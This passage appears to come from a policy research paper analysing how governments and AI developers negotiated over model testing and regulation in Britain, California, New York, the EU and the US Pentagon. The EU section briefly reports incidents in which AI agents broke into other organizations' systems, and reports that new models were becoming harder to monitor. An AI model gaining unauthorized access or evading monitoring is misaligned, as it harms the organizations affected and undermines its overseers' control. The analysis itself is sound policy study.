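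The government has a narrower route in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy and water. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers were exploring powers to restrict dangerous AI systems by 4 September, before Politico reported the American request. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that it would let ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refused. For example, if a power company relied on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure that would help the government understand AI security incidents and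 prevent repeats, with further regulations and a consultation still to come. Smith opposed the clause and may have read it as broadly as possible. On either account, developers could not yet know what duties they would face.

A right of access would not have settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic would have had to break British law, ignore Washington or keep the model out of Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain's only leading general-purpose developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. A stricter law could therefore deprive Britain of models that its businesses and cyber defenders want.

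### Alternatives and beliefs

The table gives each side's main options without a deal, and its last column follows the coding rules.

| Negotiation | Grade | Government's options without a deal | Other side's options without a deal | Perceived power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Principles only | Test public models, or legislate after all | Developers release as planned | Neither side observable |
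| Seoul, May 2024 | Voluntary, with a date | Legislate separately in each country | Developers keep their safety plans private | Neither side observable |
| First American agreements, August 2024 | Voluntary, with named duties | Test public models, or ask Congress for a law | Developers release without a federal test and face more pressure for state laws | Neither side observable |
| New American agreements, May 2026 | Voluntary, with named duties | Try to impose reviews by executive order | Developers release as planned and risk such an order | Neither side observable |
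| Britain's access to American models, October 2026 | Principles only | Britain tests models after release | Washington keeps the first look for itself | Neither side observable |
| British AI bill, still open in December 2026 | Talks only | Britain relies on goodwill and the cyber bill | Developers delay or withhold models in Britain | Britain weak, developers not observable |

Only one of the twelve entries reveals a belief, and it depends on Narayan's remark about relying on other countries' technology. He made the remark a day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, so it can't count as evidence for that negotiation, but it does count for the bill. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he promised in a speech the same day to "legislate wherever necessary". Under the coding rules, his admission of reliance outweighs his threat to legislate.

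The entry is still tentative. Narayan wanted Britain to develop more of its own technology, and stressing the country's dependence helped that argument. Burnham, who had more say over the bill, may also have had a different view.

### Did testing cost too little to refuse?

Developers may have agreed to testing because it cost them little and was partly useful. Government specialists look for flaws at public expense, and a developer can tell customers and legislators that officials have examined its model. The American institute, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

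A developer and a government can disagree about their bargaining power and still reach an agreement if testing costs the developer little enough. Suppose testing has a net cost of 1 to the developer and a strict law would cost it 20. The developer should agree if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of the law by more than five percentage points. If it expects a rise of 10 points and the government expects 60, it still signs. With the same beliefs but a net cost of 8, the developer would refuse, because it would need to expect a rise of more than 40 points to sign, and its refusal would surprise the government. If testing is worth more to the developer than it costs, the developer will agree without any threat.

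Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Developers with very different relations with Washington accepted similar agreements, and Anthropic kept its own during a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. When the American request gave Anthropic more to lose by sharing with Britain, it stopped sharing. Britain has no agreement on the more demanding proposal for a regulator that could block a release.

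But handing over a model without safeguards isn't obviously a small concession, since a leak could be disastrous. Meta was also not among the five companies that Tom's Hardware counted as testing partners in May 2026. If testing were a very small concession, Meta would probably have joined too, unless CAISI never asked.

What happened after Bletchley is even harder to explain by the low burden on developers alone. Britain asked for little there and had said it was in no hurry to legislate, yet by April 2024 developers had not provided most of the access they had promised. Access improved that June, when Labour was campaigning on binding rules and leading comfortably in the polls. The first American agreements came as California was passing its bill, and those of May 2026 came as the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Developers may have needed some fear of a law to accept even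 undemanding tests. But UK AISI had also spent the months before access improved hiring experts and working out how to test, which would have made its requests easier to grant regardless of what developers expected Parliament to do.

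## California and New York: from a vetoed bill to binding disclosure laws

In August 2024, as OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing to voluntary federal tests, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made safety duties compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The governor, the author and most of the companies were the same both times, so the two bills are probably the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the AI cases.

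### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan that included a testing procedure, and be able to stop the training and shut down every copy the developer controlled.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from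 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million, plus damages. A court could have compared a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

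### Concessions that won few supporters

Wiener amended the bill heavily in mid-August 2024. He replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones and removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Some of the changes came from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if he amended it. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*.

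In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and the version it wanted. Its main complaint had been that the state could punish a developer before any harm occurred, and Wiener had narrowed that power a good deal. Anthropic still disliked the attorney general's right to seek court orders before any harm, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the audit rules. The audit rules had become stricter in one way, as a state agency could now set binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said a few days later that California should probably pass the bill.

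Most of the industry still opposed the bill. OpenAI warned that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters criticizing the bill, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Even some of Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

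Wiener's concessions may have won so little because he couldn't make them conditional. A party to a contract can withhold concessions until the other side signs, but a softened bill gives the same relief to companies that keep fighting it. Suppose the amended bill would cost a developer $10 million, and the chance of a veto is 50% if the developer keeps opposing it but 20% if it stops. The developer's expected cost is $5 million if it keeps opposing the bill and $8 million if it stops. Unless lobbying costs more than the $3 million difference, the developer is better off accepting the concessions and still asking for a veto.

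The legislature passed the bill anyway, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

### Newsom's stated reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI.

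The governor began the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but didn't mention the bill's liability rules or the warnings that companies would leave. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense industry lobbying campaign, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, attributes the veto to that pressure.

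Newsom seems to have cared more about how heavy SB 1047's duties were than about how the bill selected models. When he vetoed it, he objected to singling out the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This was not quite a contradiction, because he had objected to strict duties that depended on size, and SB 53's duties were much lighter.

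### What SB 53 dropped and kept

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized the bill. The group's final report, in June 2025, focused mainly on transparency and incident reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report may have encouraged Wiener to add duties in both areas to SB 53 in July. Until then, SB 53 had mainly protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing cluster.

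The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the last column, "gave way" means that a side accepted less than it had wanted. Most developers had wanted no state law.

| Issue | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | Legislators |
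| Testing | Compulsory before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | Large developers follow their own published plan and summarize the results | Mostly legislators |
| Shutdown | Compulsory ability to shut a model down | No such duty | Legislators |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | Legislators |
| Maximum penalty | 10% to 30% of the cost of training computation, plus damages | $1 million per violation | Legislators |
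| Safety plan | Published | Published by large developers, with a penalty for not following it | Developers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Both |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for all employees and contractors | Protection for employees who manage serious safety risks | Both |

Legislators gave up far more than developers did, but the penalty for ignoring a published plan turned a voluntary promise that many developers had made at the Seoul summit into a legal duty. Developers still write their own plans, and a vague plan is easier to comply with. Anthropic had warned in its 2024 letter that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

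SB 53 therefore required less than Anthropic had been fairly willing to accept a year earlier. The company endorsed it in September 2025 and appears to have been the only leading developer to do so before Newsom signed it. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The law also helped companies that wanted uniform rules, because it overrides new city and county rules on the same risks and allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. However, the public record contains less evidence of developers bargaining over SB 53 than over SB 1047. SB 53 still narrowly qualifies as a negotiated agreement, mainly because Anthropic's published demands and its endorsement match much of what the law requires.

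### How New York's governor changed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. The New York bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

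Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to change it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a $500 million revenue threshold like California's, lower penalties and a new state oversight office among the changes. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law has no audit requirement but keeps the 72-hour deadline.

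Hochul signed the stricter text first and had to trust legislators to pass her changes afterwards. They could have kept the law they had originally wanted, but they probably had little to gain by doing so, since they would need her signature on later bills and the law would not take effect until 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

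This procedure may have saved the bill. Newsom vetoed a finished text, whereas Hochul could negotiate changes after the legislature had voted. If New York's legislators had misjudged what their governor would accept, they lost some provisions instead of the whole bill.

The developers' role is less clear. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said in the signing announcement that "we defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). Hochul's changes also brought the law closer to California's, which suited companies that wanted uniform rules. But the known negotiations were between her and the legislature, so the RAISE Act, though binding, may not be an agreement with developers.

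By late November 2026, New York was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had to register through a state website by 1 January. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

### Audits return

Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws, but Tam notes that it also requires independent compliance audits every year from 2028. An audit requirement was one of the duties that California dropped after the veto.

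California returned to audits on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state AI law. SB 813 lets the state give some auditors a higher, voluntary credential. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

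An early draft of SB 813 might have given companies much more legal protection than the final version does. In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticized the bill for letting developers use certification to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the final version, an audit may help a developer in court but isn't conclusive.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it didn't want separate California standards. OpenAI supported them on the day Newsom signed them and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The new duties fell mainly on auditors, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting them. It had also preferred federal rules all along, so its support was less of a reversal of its 2024 position than it seems.

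Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward parts of the new system. He also asked for expert advice on placing auditors inside leading AI companies, having them verify safety plans, and requiring a government-verified "kill switch" for advanced models. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement.

### What the lobbying reveals

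The warnings that talent would leave California are poor evidence of what developers believed, because OpenAI risked nothing by making the claim. As Wiener pointed out, SB 1047 didn't depend on where a developer was based, so OpenAI couldn't have avoided it by moving its offices. A developer would have had to give up its Californian customers to avoid the bill. The warning could still have influenced Newsom, who had jobs and tax revenue to protect, even if no leading developer seriously planned to leave.

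In its letter, Anthropic made a more useful forecast, saying it feared that Congress "simply will not" act in time. OpenAI, by contrast, asked California to leave the matter to federal policy. The two companies may have expected different things from Washington, or OpenAI may have preferred a weaker law or none. Anthropic wanted some regulation and used its prediction to argue for it, so the prediction wasn't an admission of weakness.

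The industry's campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws continued through both states' negotiations. After the US Senate voted in July 2025 to drop the proposed freeze on these laws, President Trump pursued the same goal with an executive order on 11 December that told federal agencies to challenge them. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold federal funds, but lacked the force of an act of Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. She may have thought the threat was weak, but the coding rules exclude her signature as evidence because it ended the talks.

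In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to back candidates who favored lighter, national rules. That November it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Spending on this scale shows that the donors took state laws seriously, but not whether they felt strong, because they might have been either pressing an advantage or trying to avoid a defeat they thought likely.

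Developers' perceived power is therefore "not observable" for all of these laws. Only the entry for SB 53's sponsors can be filled in, and it is "weak". Wiener had called the veto a setback for oversight, so he hadn't adopted Newsom's view, yet he gave up liability, audits and the release ban before the new bill reached the governor. These concessions suggest he thought another veto would be worse, although the expert report may also have persuaded him.

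### Had power shifted, or had the demand shrunk?

It seems more likely that SB 53 succeeded because legislators reduced their demands until Newsom would sign than because the state had become more powerful. This brought the bill within his win-set, which SB 1047 had fallen outside. A more powerful state should have passed a law at least as strict as SB 1047, but SB 53 was much milder. Support in the state Senate had also barely changed, with 29 votes in favor both times, and the governor was the same person.

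Between the two bills, the Senate strengthened California's bargaining position by voting against a freeze on state AI laws. If Congress had passed the freeze, developers would have had little reason to accept SB 53 in any form. The vote may explain why a deal was still possible in September 2025, but it can't explain why the terms had become weaker.

The timing counts against the idea that the state demanded less because it had lost bargaining power to developers. Newsom rejected the stricter approach and commissioned the expert report in September 2024, before Trump had won the election. Trump's return to office in January 2025 did give developers an ally against state regulation, and a shift in power toward them would explain the weaker terms better. If that shift had also led the state to demand less, the two explanations would be hard to separate.

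A better explanation is that legislators learned what Newsom would accept. In 2024 they sent him a demanding bill without knowing his limit, much like the government in the earlier example that gambled on a low offer. The veto and the report gave them a much better idea of that limit, and SB 53 was a safer offer. If so, their important mistake in 2024 was misjudging the governor. They could have judged the developers' power correctly and still lost the bill, although the developers' lobbying may well have affected how much Newsom would accept.

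The events of 2026 are harder to explain by lawmakers demanding less. Illinois made audits compulsory, and Newsom began to consider measures close to those he had once rejected. By then, political conditions had probably shifted in favor of stricter rules. But California's new audits are voluntary, and those in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so no developer has yet had to comply with the kind of duty that contributed to the veto of SB 1047.

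## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers did not have to meet its requirements. In the European Union (EU), the binding law came first, and developers then negotiated over how to comply. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Signing the accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to meet the Act's requirements.

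The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that legislators added general-purpose models late and left these duties rather vague. They chose a code of practice because formal technical standards would have taken too long to write.

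### What a developer gains by signing

Signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove their compliance another way, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Suppose complying through the code costs a developer €10 million and proving compliance another way costs €14 million. Without the Act, refusing to sign would cost nothing, so the developer would sign only if it feared some other consequence of refusing. With the Act, signing saves it €4 million. The drafters could therefore add duties costing almost €4 million more, and a developer that intended to comply would still sign.

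The developer could also ignore its duties and risk a fine. If signing costs 10 and a fine would cost 100, ignoring them is cheaper as long as the developer puts the chance of a fine below 10%. Whether a developer signed could therefore still depend on how likely it thought enforcement was, even though the Act had settled its duties. Enforcement was also some way off. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in 2027 for those already on the market.

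The European Commission, the EU's executive, had its own reasons to want developers to sign the code. If the code failed, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules, but it would have had to write them. Checking each developer's own method of compliance would also have strained its AI Office, where only 40 of 140 staff worked on safety in 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

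### OpenAI's remark about leaving

A developer can escape the Act by leaving the EU. In May 2023, while the European Parliament was working on its version of the law, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

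The original remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI believed, because Altman gave up nothing by making it. It was also conditional, and he may only have meant that some of the draft rules were technically impossible to follow. The retraction is more credible under the coding rules, since it weakened OpenAI's position, although Altman also had European customers to reassure. That September, three months before negotiators agreed on the Act, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. An office is a small investment compared with a market of 450 million people, but a company that seriously expected to leave would probably not have opened one.

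OpenAI therefore probably expected to stay, but it may not have felt weak, because it may have expected to get better terms by lobbying. In a 2022 paper that Time magazine later published, OpenAI told EU officials that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. The final Act did not automatically classify such systems as high-risk. The evidence on OpenAI's threat to leave is fairly good, but its perceived power is "not observable".

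### From the first draft to the final code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed on 10 July, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

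On model evaluation, the drafts moved toward what developers wanted. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The third required developers to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It made assessing most threats to fundamental rights optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and the final code requires developers to look for such risks too, but with more discretion than for the four.

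The second draft included key performance indicators, which are measurable tests of whether a developer has kept a commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with more detailed reporting and said that readers should not expect them in the final version either.

Developers had less success opposing outside testing. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, complained that the drafts required third-party testing, which the Act did not. The requirement survived, but with two exemptions. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer that releases frequent small upgrades could often use the first exemption.

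Under the code, developers disclose information mainly to the AI Office. They send it a report on each model, normally by the day of release, and must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may learn less than it does under California's law. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that the code's third draft did not require these reports to disclose conflicts of interest or explain how outsiders could review them. The paper suggests this may be partly because industry complained about heavy-handed rules.

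It is hard to say whose pressure produced which change. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained that large developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had much less access. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code. The indicators and the longer list of required risks were already gone by then, so the letter didn't cause their removal, though Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation in Paris that February. American pressure may have delayed the final text, but there is little sign that it changed the terms on testing, since the outside testing requirement remained after the letter.

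### Who signed

By 1 August 2025 the Commission had listed 26 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite Walker's complaints, but warned that the code might slow European AI development.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had said in February that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, and in July he said that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act. Google had also publicly criticized the drafts but signed, so an observer could hardly have predicted either company's decision from its criticism alone.

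Meta had gone further in July 2024, when it said it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. This made a refusal more believable than anything Altman had said. But Meta was mainly worried about data protection law, and it gave these models away elsewhere, so it lost little direct revenue. Its perceived power is also "not observable". Meta may have thought its own method of compliance would be cheaper, doubted that the Commission would fine it, or wanted to discourage other governments from copying the code.

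xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected especially to the copyright rules. It still has to comply with the Act on transparency and copyright, but can choose how. This is roughly what the cost example predicts, since a developer should sign a chapter only when that is cheaper than proving compliance another way.

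The code itself is a voluntary agreement with named duties. The penalties come from the Act, and they also apply to Meta.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

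| Power | What the Commission can get | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Documents and answers about safety, copyright and incidents | Several rounds since August |
| Model evaluations | Direct access to a model for officials or experts they appoint | None announced |
| Market restrictions | Limits on a model, or its withdrawal or recall | A spokesman raised the possibility in September |
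| Fines | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

An implementing regulation explains how developers must provide access for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

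Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It is therefore unclear whether developers had to respond. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that they had all done so.

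ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. The Act explicitly requires evaluation, but not evaluation by outsiders. If the Commission takes her view, Meta may have to accept much of the outside testing in the code it refused to sign.

Enforcement soon focused on that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three other organizations. Both companies told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin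 (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

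On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected organizations. Pisonero Hernández reported Virkkunen as saying that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office had its full powers in August. If she believed this, waiting favored the Commission, but she said it publicly during talks with Anthropic, perhaps to hurry the company.

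In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides then argued for months over what kind of access the agency would get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic also told the Commission it needed permission from the US government. This was probably not a bluff, since Washington did restrict foreign access to the model for a time. How much power each side was perceived to have can't be observed in this case.

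ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission's new powers may explain the timing, but so may Washington's easing of its restrictions. OpenAI had given the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, before the Commission had these powers. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

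### Legal authority without early access

The Commission's power depends heavily on whether a developer wants to sell its model in Europe. A recall does not threaten a developer that has no plans to do so. Anthropic was close to this position with Mythos, which it offered to so few customers that a restriction in Europe would have cost the company little.

It is also uncertain how far the Act applies before a model is released. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

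Britain had no legal power to demand models, yet its institute tested the original Mythos well before ENISA had access to any version. The institute also went without Mythos 5.1 at first. Legal authority was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for early access, and the US government's attitude seems to have mattered more.

The lack of early access also weakens the threat of a fine. If the developer with a €20 billion turnover thinks the Commission has a 5% chance of discovering and punishing a hidden breach, even the maximum fine has an expected cost of only €30 million. Uuk summarizes an open letter criticizing the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers say about themselves. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments. These should make developers' statements easier to check.

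The Commission has had more success with disclosure, where it got answers from every developer it asked and could demand more when voluntary documents fell short. Its authority seems to give it bargaining power over models already on sale. If the planned proceedings establish that the Act covers failures during internal testing, that power could extend to unreleased models, which European officials have so far had to ask to see.

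## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: a failed contract and a lifted export ban

Anthropic had two disputes with the Trump administration in the first half of 2026. In the first, the Pentagon wanted to remove two limits on how it could use the company's Claude models, and the talks failed in February. In the second, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, then lifted the ban 18 days later. The company and the president were the same in both disputes, so comparing them may show which other factors determine whether talks succeed.

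The Pentagon dispute concerned permitted uses of Claude, not testing. The department and its cloud suppliers already tested each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic didn't run or supervise those tests. The dispute is still relevant to testing and disclosure because it showed other developers what this administration might do to a company that refused its terms. The lawsuits that followed made public some private emails and an account of a closed meeting, so there is better evidence about this dispute than about most AI negotiations.

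### The limits Anthropic would not drop

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the talks and sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

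Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI would make possible. From early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording.

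Both sides then took public positions that made compromise harder. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own. That month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would have made it embarrassing for him to abandon those limits. This resembles Schelling's tactic of tying one's own hands in a negotiation, although neither man faced a penalty if he changed his mind.

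Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

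The two threats don't fit together well, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is indispensable. But both were meant to make refusing a deal worse for Anthropic. Without the threats, Anthropic would have lost only one contract by refusing, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The threats meant that Anthropic could lose much of its other business or the limits themselves.

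Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

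On 4 March, however, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No contract followed.

### Two courts and two answers

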